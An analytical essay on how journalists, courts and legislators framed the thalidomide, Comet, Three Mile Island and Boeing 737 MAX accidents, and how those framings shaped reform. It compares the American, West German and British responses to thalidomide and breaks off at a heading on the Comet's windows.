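# How the framing of early technological accidents shaped later policy

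## Four accidents and the terms for comparing them

Most complex technologies have a few famous early accidents, and the accepted explanation of them can shape the rules for the technology long afterwards. Journalists, courts, official inquiries, companies, campaigners and legislators all influence that explanation. Communication researchers study how news accounts of one event differ, political scientists study when disasters lead to new laws, and safety engineers study how investigators arrive at a cause.

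The amount of harm an accident does is a poor guide to what happens next. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. It killed no one at the time, but new reactor orders in the United States, already falling, stopped. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people, and airlines fly the 737 MAX today. Some of that difference must come from things that have little to do with how the accidents were explained, such as the price of electricity or the airlines' need for planes. It is harder to say how much of the rest the explanations account for. Two older cases help: the drug thalidomide and the Comet, the first jet airliner in passenger service.

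### What happened

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957, without testing it on pregnant animals. Other firms sold it in dozens of countries, and many women took it for morning sickness. In early pregnancy the drug stops a fetus's limbs, and often its internal organs, from forming properly. Most estimates put the number of affected births at 10,000 or more, and many of the babies died. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in West Germany in late November 1961, within two weeks of a warning from the paediatrician Widukind Lenz. Decades later doctors began prescribing it again, under strict controls, for a complication of leprosy and for a blood cancer.

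The Comet, built by the British firm de Havilland, entered airline service in May 1952. Between May 1953 and April 1954 three Comets broke up in the air, one near Calcutta and two off the coast of Italy, killing all 99 people aboard. An Indian inquiry attributed the Calcutta crash to a thunderstorm. After the Italian crashes, British investigators found that repeated pressurisation had cracked the cabin's skin through metal fatigue. Britain withdrew the aircraft's certificate in April 1954. De Havilland redesigned it, and the Comet 4 carried its first passengers across the Atlantic in October 1958, three weeks ahead of Boeing's larger 707, which outsold it many times over.

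The Three Mile Island accident began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 with a fault in the non-nuclear part of the plant. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open while control room instruments indicated that it had closed. The operators did not know that cooling water was escaping, and they cut back the emergency supply. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, estimates that about two million people nearby received an average extra dose of 1 millirem, against roughly 6 from a chest X-ray. It reports "no detectable health effects", whereas a 2012 version said there were no deaths or injuries. The wording with "detectable" is more careful because, on the usual assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose, the exposure would cause about one extra cancer death among the two million, which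 no study could find. The damaged reactor, Unit 2, never ran again. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident*, the undamaged Unit 1 was still one of the country's best-performing units when it closed in 2019.

The first 737 MAX to crash was Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, with 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, with 157 aboard. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, identifies the same trigger in both crashes. A faulty sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air, sent wrong readings to flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).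 MCAS then repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to counter it. NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe* reports that regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months and let it return in November 2020 after Boeing made safety upgrades.

### Attention and explanation

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden and fairly rare event that harms a particular place or group of people, or reveals that such harm is possible, and that policymakers and the public learn of at virtually the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) takes this definition from the political scientist Thomas Birkland, who spoke only of "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention a disaster will attract. The air crashes and the meltdown fit the definition well. Thalidomide fits it awkwardly, since the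 harm built up over four years, one family at a time, and only its discovery was sudden.

Attention to an event does not determine what should be done about it. DeLeo and colleagues point out that school shootings are prominent on the American political agenda but seldom change policy, because each side has its own version of the problem. Each version is a frame, meaning an account of an event that sets out what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame and what should be done. Framing is the process by which journalists, officials, companies, courts and campaigners promote one frame over others.

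In *Framing*, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) describes framing as a matter of selection and salience. A writer picks out some aspects of a situation and makes them more noticeable, and so defines a problem, diagnoses a cause, passes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news. Writers using it presented civil wars abroad as the problem, named communist rebels as the source, condemned them as atheist aggressors and recommended American support for the other side. A news story need not contain all four parts of a frame, and readers often supply the missing ones.

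Entman illustrates the power of selection with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those who read this wording, 72 percent chose the certain option. Other participants read the same choice in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme, and only 22 percent chose it. Each participant read only one wording, however, whereas people who follow the news after an accident usually hear several accounts. Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, since readers bring their own beliefs.

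Most disputes after an accident are over the diagnosis of the cause. The political scientist Deborah Stone supplied terms for these disputes in an article in Political Science Quarterly (1989). She used "causal story" for the kind of cause that a frame assigns, and sorted causal stories by whether somebody acted on purpose and whether they intended the result. If neither is true, the cause is accidental, such as weather or luck. If both are true, it is intentional. *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter in an open textbook on public administration, gives the example of cigarette makers who kept selling after they had evidence of harm. Stone called the cause inadvertent when people acted on purpose but did not foresee the result, and she included carelessness as well as honest mistakes. The cause is mechanical when a machine, or a person following orders like one, carries out what somebody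 else designed. The textbook's example is the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018, which a person sent by mistake. Officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system.

The choice of story affects who is blamed. An accidental story blames no one, so a company or agency in trouble has good reason to insist that no one could have seen the event coming. An intentional story calls for prosecution. The 2000 crash of a Concorde near Paris could be explained by more than one story. French prosecutors put Continental Airlines and five individuals on trial for manslaughter over a strip of metal that had dropped from one of the airline's planes onto the runway. *Systems accidents, blaming, and policy* (2010), a blog post that applies Stone's ideas to the trial, asks why a bit of debris could destroy a tyre, and why a piece of tyre could damage the wing and rupture a fuel tank. These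 questions lead to design changes rather than a trial. Concorde's crash led to both, and engineers had already lined its tanks and changed its tyres before it flew again in 2001.

### One crash, four explanations

Lion Air flight 610 shows how much the remedies for a single accident can differ. Nobody seriously disputes the physical sequence. The day before the crash, a mechanic fitted the aircraft with a refurbished sensor that gave wrong readings. On flight 610, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the pilots lost control.

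One explanation was pilot error. Eight days after the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin directing crews to existing procedures for a runaway stabilizer, the tail surface that MCAS moves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, issued an emergency directive the next day. Neither document mentioned MCAS. The explanation had some factual support, because another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before the crash and had landed safely. A third pilot riding in the cockpit had recognised the problem, and the crew had cut power to the stabilizer with two switches. If pilots were the problem, the remedy was to remind and train them, and in January 2019 Boeing proposed that written material on MCAS would be enough training.

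The committee staff thought this unfair to the crew, and their case is strong. The captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s and the first officer more than 4,200. Neither Boeing nor the FAA had told pilots that MCAS existed. The captain of the previous flight had not recorded his crew's use of the switches in the maintenance log. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, objected that Boeing had not accounted for the many other warnings going off at once.

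Blaming the crew is an old habit in aviation. *The complexity of failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) cites a count of investigated US accidents from 1999 to 2006. Investigators attributed 96 percent of them largely to the flight crew, and 81 percent solely to people. These figures record investigators' conclusions, so they cannot show how often pilots were at fault. Dekker and colleagues suggest that investigators and organisations both prefer an account with one broken component, human or otherwise, because investigators have a mandate to find a probable cause and organisations need something to fix.

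A second explanation was a design defect. MCAS took its readings from only one of the aircraft's two sensors, so a single failure could set it off. In June 2016 a Boeing employee asked colleagues what would happen if the reading was faulty, and an engineer wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. The remedy for a design defect is engineering, and the revised software compares both sensors and acts only once each time it triggers.

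A third framing was corporate concealment. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had defrauded the US government by concealing information about the aircraft (Levin, 2021, *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle 737 Max fraud charge*). The remedies that follow from this framing are punishment and compensation. Of the total, $1.77 billion was for Boeing's airline customers, $500 million was for the families of the dead, and $243.6 million, under a tenth, was a criminal penalty (DW, 2021, *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle US criminal probe*).

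The fourth explanation was that the regulator had failed. Under delegated certification, the FAA lets a manufacturer's own employees carry out safety approvals on its behalf. In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39 percent of respondents in that role believed they had experienced undue pressure. The survey does not show that pressure changed any decision about MCAS. Stronger evidence for this explanation is that the FAA made its first detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, three months after the first crash. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure replied that if a compliant aircraft crashes twice in five months, the regulations themselves need repair. That inference is a bit quick, since one bad engineering judgement could slip through decent rules. Under this explanation,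 the remedy is legislation.

These four explanations are compatible. The US Air Force's instruction on safety investigations, which the accident analyst Peter Ladkin quotes, counts something as a cause if correcting or avoiding it would prevent the mishap. By that test, the crew's response, the single sensor, the failure to tell pilots about MCAS and weak oversight were probably all causes of the loss of flight 610. The dispute was over which of them deserved a response, since naming a cause under this definition already identifies something that somebody could have corrected. For more than four months, until the Ethiopian crash, the main public response was a reminder to pilots, which suited the explanation of pilot error. The aircraft stayed in service while Boeing worked on a software change.

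### Reform and abandonment

Reform means that a technology stays in use with changed designs, rules or institutions. Abandonment means that people give up a product, a firm's programme or a whole technology. One accident can lead to reform at one of these levels and abandonment at another.

| Accident | Harm | Product | Firm's programme | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, 1957–61 | 10,000 or more affected births | Abandonment as a sedative; later return under strict controls | Reform: Grünenthal went on making medicines under stricter laws | Reform of drug regulation |
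| Comet, 1953–54 | 99 deaths in three break-ups | Abandonment of the Comet 1 as an airliner | Reform: the Comet 4, from 1958 | Reform of jet airliner design |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No detectable health effects | Abandonment of Unit 2 | Reform: Unit 1 restarted in 1985 | Reform of working US reactors; new orders stopped |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 deaths | Reform: new software and pilot training | Reform: Boeing kept building it under closer FAA control | Reform of aircraft certification |

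Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX differ less when they are compared at the same level. Both accidents led to reform of the machines already in use, and the NRC lists changes after Three Mile Island to operator training, control-room instruments and inspection that reached every American plant. The remaining difference is spillover, the spread of distrust from one failed product to others of its kind. Many Americans doubted reactors in general after 1979, while few people proposed giving up jet airliners after 2019.

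The labels also depend on when they are applied. In 1970 thalidomide looked like a plain case of abandonment, but now it looks like a mixed one. Three Mile Island's Unit 1 closed in 2019, mainly because it was losing money, and in 2024 its owner announced a plan to restart it.

### What the evidence can and cannot settle

Inquiry reports, court files and statutes let a historian follow who proposed which explanation and what the law then required, but the people who write them are often parties to the argument, as the Democratic staff who wrote the House report were. Content analysis codes a defined sample of news items by fixed rules so that frames can be counted, which guards against quoting only the stories that suit a thesis. Entman's warning about influence applies to this method, and he adds that coders often tally positive and negative phrases as if readers gave every phrase equal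 weight. Surveys and experiments study readers directly. Researchers can change a few words and measure the effect, but the participants are usually reading about an invented accident and are not legislators who vote on aviation bills.

Figures on reactor orders or air travel show what happened to a technology. To attribute any of that to an accident, a study has to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the accident. American reactor orders, for example, were already declining before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. One way to estimate the counterfactual is to compare many accidents, but there are few cases and they differ in too many respects at once. An American utility that no longer wanted reactors in 1979 could order a coal plant, while an airline with 737 MAXs on order in 2019 had only one other large supplier, Airbus, and faced a wait of several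 years.

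## Thalidomide: one drug, three national responses

Thalidomide allows a cleaner comparison of national responses than most accidents, because one drug caused the same injuries in several countries at about the same time. Journalists, courts and legislators in each country responded under their own rules.

About 5,000 of the affected children, roughly half the world total, were West German, according to DW. Britain had about 450. For the United States, the journalist Morton Mintz gives 10 and WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) gives 17. Yet the US Congress passed a new drug law within a year of the drug's withdrawal in Germany, while Britain took seven years and West Germany nearly fifteen. The countries with more injuries took longer to legislate, so the size of the disaster does not explain how quickly each country acted.

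### United States: a disaster elsewhere

The United States already had a drug law passed after a mass poisoning. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a toxic chemical related to antifreeze. The mixture killed 105 people, according to *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*. In 1938 Congress introduced premarket approval, which bars a company from selling a product until a regulator has judged the evidence for it. The requirement covered only safety, and it was weak because approval was automatic after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected.

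The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who wrote the FDA history *Reputation and Power* (2010), doubts that the deaths alone produced that law. Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, a review by a former FDA employee, summarises his argument. Newspapers gave the poisonings little space at first, and most of the victims were African-American men. Public sympathy grew after a report, written with the Department of Agriculture's help, drew attention to the death of a young white girl. The FDA had been asking for the power to approve drugs for some time before the poisonings. On this account, white readers' sympathy for the girl helped officials who already wanted a law.

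In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company, Grünenthal's American licensee, applied to sell thalidomide. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency. Each time she found the safety evidence incomplete, the 60-day review period started again. Around the end of the year, reports of nerve damage in patients in Britain gave her a firmer reason to wait. The drug was still unapproved in the United States when Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961, and Merrell dropped its application the following March.

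The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* correctly notes that the FDA had never rejected thalidomide. It adds that the agency would probably have approved the drug eventually. That guess is doubtful, since by May 1961 Kelsey was asking Merrell for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. In any case, the fourteen-month delay was long enough for the drug's harms to become known before it could be sold in the United States.

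While Merrell waited, it gave doctors 2.5 million tablets, in what Mintz called a promotional stunt. Companies could send unapproved drugs to doctors for research. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drugs for rare diseases, the only conditions were that the recipients be qualified investigators and that the drug be labeled for investigational use. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* records that about 20,000 patients took the tablets.

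Meanwhile, Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, began antitrust subcommittee hearings on drug prices and patents in 1959, according to FDA historian John Swann in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* (2012). The resulting bill, S. 1552, would have required companies to license their patented drugs to competitors and to prove that new drugs worked. The two requirements were related because companies charged high prices for new drugs, and buyers had no good way of knowing whether these were any better than cheap old ones.

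By the spring of 1962 the price clauses were in trouble. In *Letter to Senator Eastland on Pending Legislation Relating to Drug Marketing*, President Kennedy (1962) accepted that the licensing clause needed more study and urged the Senate Judiciary Committee, which Eastland chaired, to pass the rest, including safeguards for the "reliability and effectiveness" of drugs. He also asked for a power to withdraw any drug whose efficacy or safety was in substantial doubt, though the letter did not mention thalidomide.

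Americans widely learned of the injured children abroad in April 1962, the month of that letter, according to Mintz's recollections in Nieman Reports' *Voyages of Discovery Into New Media*. Kefauver's opponents still gutted the bill in June, at a meeting he knew nothing about. One of his aides offered the *Washington Post* a story about a woman at the FDA who had fought to keep a dangerous sedative off the market. One reporter turned it down. An editor then gave it to Mintz, who had never written about drugs, because the editor wanted an interviewer with "a capacity for outrage".

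The story ran on the front page on 15 July 1962, under a headline that called Kelsey a heroine who had kept a bad drug off the market. Mintz was more careful in his opening paragraphs (republished in Mintz 2018), where he wrote that she had refused "to be hurried into approving" the drug because she regarded its safety as unproved. Carpenter describes her public triumph as "a carefully timed leak designed to influence the passage of impending legislation". Mintz's own account of the tip supports this judgement about the senator's staff, though nobody disputes that Kelsey did what he reported.

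The bill then moved quickly. Seventeen days after the story appeared, a Senate hearing under Hubert Humphrey made the figure of 2.5 million tablets public. In August Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal. That month the Senate passed the bill unanimously after defeating a provision meant to lower prices, according to a newspaper article of the time, *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill*. On 10 October Kennedy signed the bill, which became known as the Kefauver-Harris Amendments.

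Time's *Medicine* (1962) listed the main changes. A manufacturer now had to satisfy the FDA that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and a drug was no longer approved automatically if the agency did not respond. Companies had to test a drug on animals, including pregnant ones, before trying it on people. The FDA could order a drug off the market at once. Time expected no fall in drug prices, although prices had been the original reason for Kefauver's inquiry.

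Thalidomide rescued a bill written for another purpose. Kefauver's hearings were three years old when Kelsey's name reached the newspapers, and Kennedy had already asked for the efficacy rule. *50 Years Ago*, an anniversary article for the FDA (Clarke, 2012), comes close to crediting thalidomide with the idea for the legislation when it suggests that the legislation might never have been proposed without Kelsey and two congressmen. An introduction to an oral history in the National Library of Medicine is more accurate in saying that without thalidomide there would probably have been no legislation.

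The efficacy rule in the 1962 US drug law was an odd response to thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. The drug was unsafe, and Frances Kelsey of the FDA had held it up using the safety test in force since 1938. The argument that efficacy is part of safety, because nobody should run any risk for a medicine that does nothing, applies poorly to a pill that did put people to sleep. The economist Sam Peltzman later blamed the efficacy rule for a steep fall in the number of new drugs.

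Some critics think even the safety provisions would have missed thalidomide. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* points out that the drug does not cause birth defects in pregnant rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals, and calls the amendments "crisis-driven regulatory panic". This is a good objection to the rule on pregnant animals, because a company that tested only rodents could have passed, but it is weaker against the law as a whole. The new controls on research would have prevented Merrell from sending out 2.5 million experimental tablets so casually, and those tablets harmed most of the American victims.

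Those victims were largely missing from the story Americans heard. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* observes that Mintz described a tragedy in Europe and a triumph at home while thousands of Americans were still taking the drug. Sixty years later, a survivors' group was still trying to correct this account on a website called *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*. Congress set up no compensation fund. The FDA gained the most from the episode. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette in *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010) that Kelsey's refusal was "the most vivid event" in building the agency's reputation. The FDA used that reputation to go well beyond the letter of the 1962 law, for instance in defining the phases of clinical trials.

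### West Germany: a trial without a verdict

No one in West Germany could describe thalidomide as a near miss. Widukind Lenz, the paediatrician whose warning ended the sales, played the role closest to Kelsey's, but he discovered the danger after thousands of affected children had been born. He found the link by interviewing families. Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* recounts that one father told him he suspected Contergan, the drug's German brand name, because he had read that the tablets could damage nerves, the side effect that had worried Kelsey. Grünenthal withdrew the drug only after the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* had made Lenz's suspicion public.

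The main public examination of the disaster was a criminal trial, which opened in Aachen in 1968. The defendants were Grünenthal's owner, Hermann Wirtz, and eight employees, according to Fox News' *Key dates in history of thalidomide*. Jungle World, a left-wing weekly, reports that they were charged with intentional bodily harm and negligent killing. In Deborah Stone's terms, the prosecutors were putting forward two causal stories. For the intentional story, they had to prove that the defendants had kept selling a drug they knew to be harmful, and for the inadvertent one, that they had been careless. Both required the court to decide what particular people had known and when, a much narrower question than why the country had let a company sell an untested drug to pregnant women.

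In April 1970 Grünenthal agreed to pay DM 100 million to the affected children. On 18 December 1970 the court discontinued the trial without a verdict, on the grounds that the defendants' guilt was minor and that there was no public interest in continuing. In German criminal procedure, "public interest" refers to whether punishment would serve a public purpose, not to the importance of the case, which picture alliance, a German photo agency, calls the biggest drug scandal in the country's post-war history. Jungle World also reports that the law firm of Josef Neuberger took part in the defence while Neuberger was justice minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, the state that was prosecuting. This was a clear conflict of interest, though it does not prove that he intervened.

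The federal government took over the care of the children. In June 1970, with the trial still running, it sent parliament a bill for a national foundation with DM 100 million of federal money, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Errichtung einer nationalen Stiftung* (Bundestag, 1970). Parliament passed the act in December 1971, and the foundation started the following year. The act also extinguished the families' claims against Grünenthal. The foundation was first called Hilfswerk für behinderte Kinder (relief organisation for disabled children), which mentioned neither the drug nor the company. It became the Contergan foundation only in 2005, as Deter and Markovski note in *Spät- und Folgeschäden bei Contergan-Geschädigten*, written for the Bundestag's research service. For more than thirty years, the main German institution for thalidomide's victims had a name that suited a welfare programme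 better than a response to a corporate wrong.

West Germany changed its drug regulation slowly. Its first comprehensive drug law, passed in 1961 a few months before thalidomide was withdrawn, only required manufacturers to register their products. An amendment in 1964 added duties to document testing. The Medicines Act of August 1976, which took effect in 1978, introduced full premarket approval, with proof of quality, safety and efficacy. It also made manufacturers liable for serious injuries from their drugs, whether or not anyone could show fault, and required them to carry cover for such claims. These liability rules look like a direct response to the Aachen trial.

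### United Kingdom: a quiet reform and a loud campaign

Britain reformed its drug regulation early and with little fuss. In 1963 the government set up the Committee on Safety of Drugs, under the physician Sir Derrick Dunlop. The committee had no legal powers, but the manufacturers' associations promised that their members would not test or market a new drug against its advice. It began work on that basis in 1964. It also asked doctors to report suspected side effects on yellow cards, a scheme that still exists. The Medicines Act 1968 replaced the voluntary arrangement with a licensing system, which began in 1971.

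The *Sunday Times* campaign, which most people now remember, came later and concerned compensation. The European Court of Human Rights set out the history in *The Sunday Times case* (1979). Distillers, a whisky company with a pharmaceutical subsidiary, sold the drug from April 1958 and advertised it as completely safe. In 1968 it settled 65 lawsuits. Each family withdrew the charge of negligence and received 40 percent of what it would have received if it had won outright. By 1971 another 389 claims were pending. Distillers offered a trust fund for those children on condition that every parent accepted, and five refused. By September 1972 the two sides had worked out a fund of £3.25 million.

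Publishing anything that might interfere with a pending case could be contempt of court, so on 24 September 1972 the *Sunday Times* wrote about shame rather than legal fault. It compared the £3.25 million, spread over ten years, with Distillers' pre-tax profits of £64.8 million in the previous year. The annual cost was about half of one percent of those profits. "Without in any way surrendering on negligence, Distillers could and should think again", it concluded.

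The paper also promised a second article, on how the disaster had happened. Its editor, Harold Evans, sent the government a draft, and in November the Attorney-General obtained an injunction against publication. The journalists wrote in the draft that Distillers had relied heavily on German tests, had done no animal tests for effects on the fetus, and had advertised the drug as safe for pregnant women until a month before withdrawing it. They also gave the company's defence that few firms ran such tests in 1958, and that most of the usual laboratory animals would not have revealed the harm, because only the New Zealand white rabbit among them reacted as humans did.

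English judges had in effect let journalists frame the case as a question of Distillers' generosity, but banned them from weighing the evidence on whether its carelessness had caused the injuries. The Court of Appeal lifted the ban in February 1973, but in July the House of Lords, then the highest court, had it restored in broader terms that covered any article prejudging the issue of negligence. Lord Reid accepted fair and temperate appeals to a litigant's conscience but not "trial by newspaper". Lord Diplock thought the passage about shame was contempt as well.

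The framing that the press was allowed to publish was enough to raise the settlement offer. Distillers increased it to £5 million shortly before the House of Commons debated the matter on 29 November 1972. A national campaign followed, with a threat to boycott the company's other products and public pressure from its shareholders. By January 1973 the offer was £20 million, six times the September figure, although the second article was still under injunction. Lord Reid doubted that publishing the article would have added much pressure, and the European judges agreed with him.

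The ban did hold back a public examination of the cause, and other routes to one closed as well. In 1976 the government finally refused a public inquiry. That September Distillers settled with its insurers, ten days before their case was due for trial. The insurers had refused to cover the 1973 settlement, partly on the ground that the company had not tested the drug adequately. No British court ruled on whether Distillers had been negligent.

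On 26 April 1979 the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg held, by eleven votes to nine, that the injunction had violated freedom of expression. The majority thought it "rather artificial" to separate the wider issues, which journalists had been free to discuss, from the issue of negligence. They said that responsibility for such a tragedy was a matter of public interest, and that the families had a vital interest in knowing the facts. They also noted that the English courts had lifted the injunction in 1976 while some of the cases were still open, and wondered why it had been necessary. In *Strasbourg takes over*, Berlins (1979) wrote in the *Spectator* that the government would now have to change the law. Parliament did so in the Contempt of Court Act 1981, a lasting law on journalism that came out of the thalidomide campaign.

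### What the comparison can support

| | United States | West Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit | Merrell, and a drug law with gaps | Nine men from Grünenthal, whose trial ended without a verdict | Distillers, mainly for meanness |
| Victim | Children abroad, and the American children who escaped | Children in need of public care | Children whom a rich company had underpaid |
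| Rescuer | Kelsey | Lenz, then the state | The *Sunday Times* |
| Compensation | No national fund | DM 100 million from Grünenthal and as much from the state | £20 million trust fund and lump sums |
| New binding drug law | October 1962 | August 1976 | October 1968 |
| Time since withdrawal | 11 months | Nearly 15 years | 7 years |

All three countries abandoned thalidomide as a sedative and reformed drug approval in general, and nobody influential proposed giving up new medicines. Framing had more room to affect how quickly they reformed, what the reforms contained, and who paid.

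The same injuries led to an efficacy rule in one country and no-fault liability in another, so an accident does not determine its own remedy. Explaining the difference is much harder, because the countries differed in more than how they framed the disaster. The United States had a premarket approval law to amend and a bill in the Senate, while West Germany had only just finished legislating and Britain was starting almost from nothing. Prosecuting company staff may also have slowed the German reform by drawing attention to individual guilt, but I know of no way to test that with one trial. Daemmrich (2005), in *Drug Regulation in the United States and Germany*, traces the difference to the two countries' political ideas of "the patient" and supports this explanation with case studies of four other drugs.

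The three countries did not respond independently either. In 1965 the European Economic Community adopted a directive requiring member states to authorise medicines before sale, so the West German act of 1976 was partly a late response to that directive. Comparing the countries also risks picking out the contrasts that make a good story. *The environments of reproductive and birth defects research*, a study of the United States and West Germany, argues that historians have used thalidomide to illustrate sharp national differences and have overlooked how much the two countries had in common, including their drug industries and their feminist health movements.

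The order of events within a single country is better evidence for the effect of framing, because the law and the institutions stayed the same. In Britain the facts about the drug barely changed between September 1972 and January 1973, but the compensation offer rose sixfold. In the United States the news of the injured children abroad was already public when senators gutted Kefauver's bill in June 1962, yet the Senate unanimously passed a stronger one in August. Mintz's story is the obvious explanation, but it was not the only relevant news in those ten weeks. Late in July Sherri Finkbine, a television presenter in Arizona, became national news when she sought an abortion after taking thalidomide that her husband had bought in Europe. Humphrey's hearing and the news of the 2.5 million tablets followed. Mintz had told Americans that they had escaped the disaster, and they may well have been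 frightened by learning within three weeks that they had not.

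## The Comet and the 737 MAX: inquiry reports and court records

Courts in Britain and West Germany never decided who was at fault over thalidomide. Air crashes usually leave a fuller record. By international agreement, the country where an airliner crashes normally investigates how to prevent another crash, without assigning blame. Other bodies may then ask who was at fault, as a British judge did for the Comet in a public inquiry and a committee of the US House of Representatives did for the 737 MAX. American prosecutors, judges and juries disagreed about the answer for the 737 MAX for years afterward.

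In both cases, a design fault brought down one aircraft, officials let the type keep flying, and a second crash followed. Jet travel continued after both. But the judge in the Comet inquiry blamed nobody, while the committee's Democratic staff blamed both Boeing and its regulator.

### The Comet goes back into service

On 10 January 1954 a Comet flying from Rome to London broke up off the island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. Investigators called the aircraft Yoke Peter, after its registration, G-ALYP. The British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) halted its Comet flights at once. Engineers from the airline, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which oversaw the certification of British airliners, listed everything that might have gone wrong, from fluttering control surfaces to cracks in the wing. They thought fire was the most likely cause, and de Havilland modified the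 aircraft to guard against every cause the engineers could imagine. They did not suspect the cabin structure, because de Havilland had already pressurised a test section of it about 18,000 times.

Lord Cohen, the judge who ran the inquiry, wrote in the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) that the Air Safety Board, which advised the minister, had conceded in early March that nobody had found a satisfactory cause. The Board could not rule out that the Elba crash and the earlier one near Calcutta had a common cause. It still saw no justification for special restrictions, and Comets resumed passenger flights on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet, Yoke Yoke, broke up near Naples with 21 people aboard as it neared the top of its climb out of Rome. The government withdrew the Comet's certificate on 12 April.

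The board had accepted a long list of precautions without knowing the cause. Waiting to find the cause would have been expensive, since the piece of wreckage that settled the matter did not reach investigators until August, and in March nobody expected to recover so much of the aircraft. Flying lower would have reduced the strain on the cabin and cost less than waiting, though jet engines burn far more fuel at low altitude. The board had little reason to consider it, because everyone believed that the 18,000 pressurisations had proved the cabin safe.

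### The tank at Farnborough

The government gave the problem to the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, a state research centre under Sir Arnold Hall. Hall decided to put a whole Comet through the strains of thousands of flights. His engineers built a tank around the body of another BOAC aircraft, Yoke Uncle, and filled both the tank and the cabin with water. They pumped more water into the cabin until its pressure was 8¼ pounds per square inch higher than the pressure outside, as it would be at cruising height, then released the pressure and repeated the cycle. They also flexed the wings to imitate gusts. They used water because it hardly compresses, so a failing cabin would only split, whereas air at the same pressure would have burst it with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence.

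Yoke Uncle had made 1,230 pressurised flights in service. After the equivalent of another 1,830, its cabin split from the corner of an escape-hatch window.

| Cabin | Pressurisations | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section, 1953 | About 18,000 | Cracked at a window corner |
| Yoke Uncle, in the tank, 1954 | 3,060 | Split at an escape-hatch window |
| Yoke Peter | 1,290 | Broke up near Elba |
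| Yoke Yoke | 900 | Broke up near Naples |

De Havilland's section lasted so much longer partly because the company had already used it for a strength test at twice the working pressure. That test permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, where the stress was highest. The corners then carried less stress at normal pressure, so they took longer to crack. No Comet that carried passengers had been tested this way. The company's most reassuring evidence therefore came from a cabin that its own testing had made slower to crack.

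The tank result did not persuade Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, who thought it improbable that two aircraft would both fail at around 1,000 flights if 3,000 was a fair average life. Percy Walker, who ran the structures department at Farnborough, replied that nominally identical structures under high stress can differ in life by a factor of nine or more, so a factor of three was unremarkable. Tye could not suggest another cause and agreed that fatigue was the most probable one if investigators had eliminated all the others.

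The wreckage gave more direct evidence. Hall's staff dropped wooden models of the Comet from a balloon to see how its pieces would fall, and after reviewing the flight path they moved the search to a new stretch of sea. An Italian fishing boat then brought up a piece of the cabin roof. Paint marks and scratches on the wings showed that the cabin had burst while the wings were still whole, and the roof fragment showed fatigue beside a bolt hole. The sea off Naples was too deep for salvage, so there was no such evidence for that crash. According to Hansard (1955), the minister told the House of Commons that the court could not give a definite answer about Naples but thought it at least possible that the cause was the same.

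Cohen also left the Indian finding on the Calcutta crash unchanged. The FAA's review of the accidents, *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, is inconsistent about the cause. It groups the Calcutta aircraft with those that wore out early, but also notes that the official cause has always been the storm.

### The square windows

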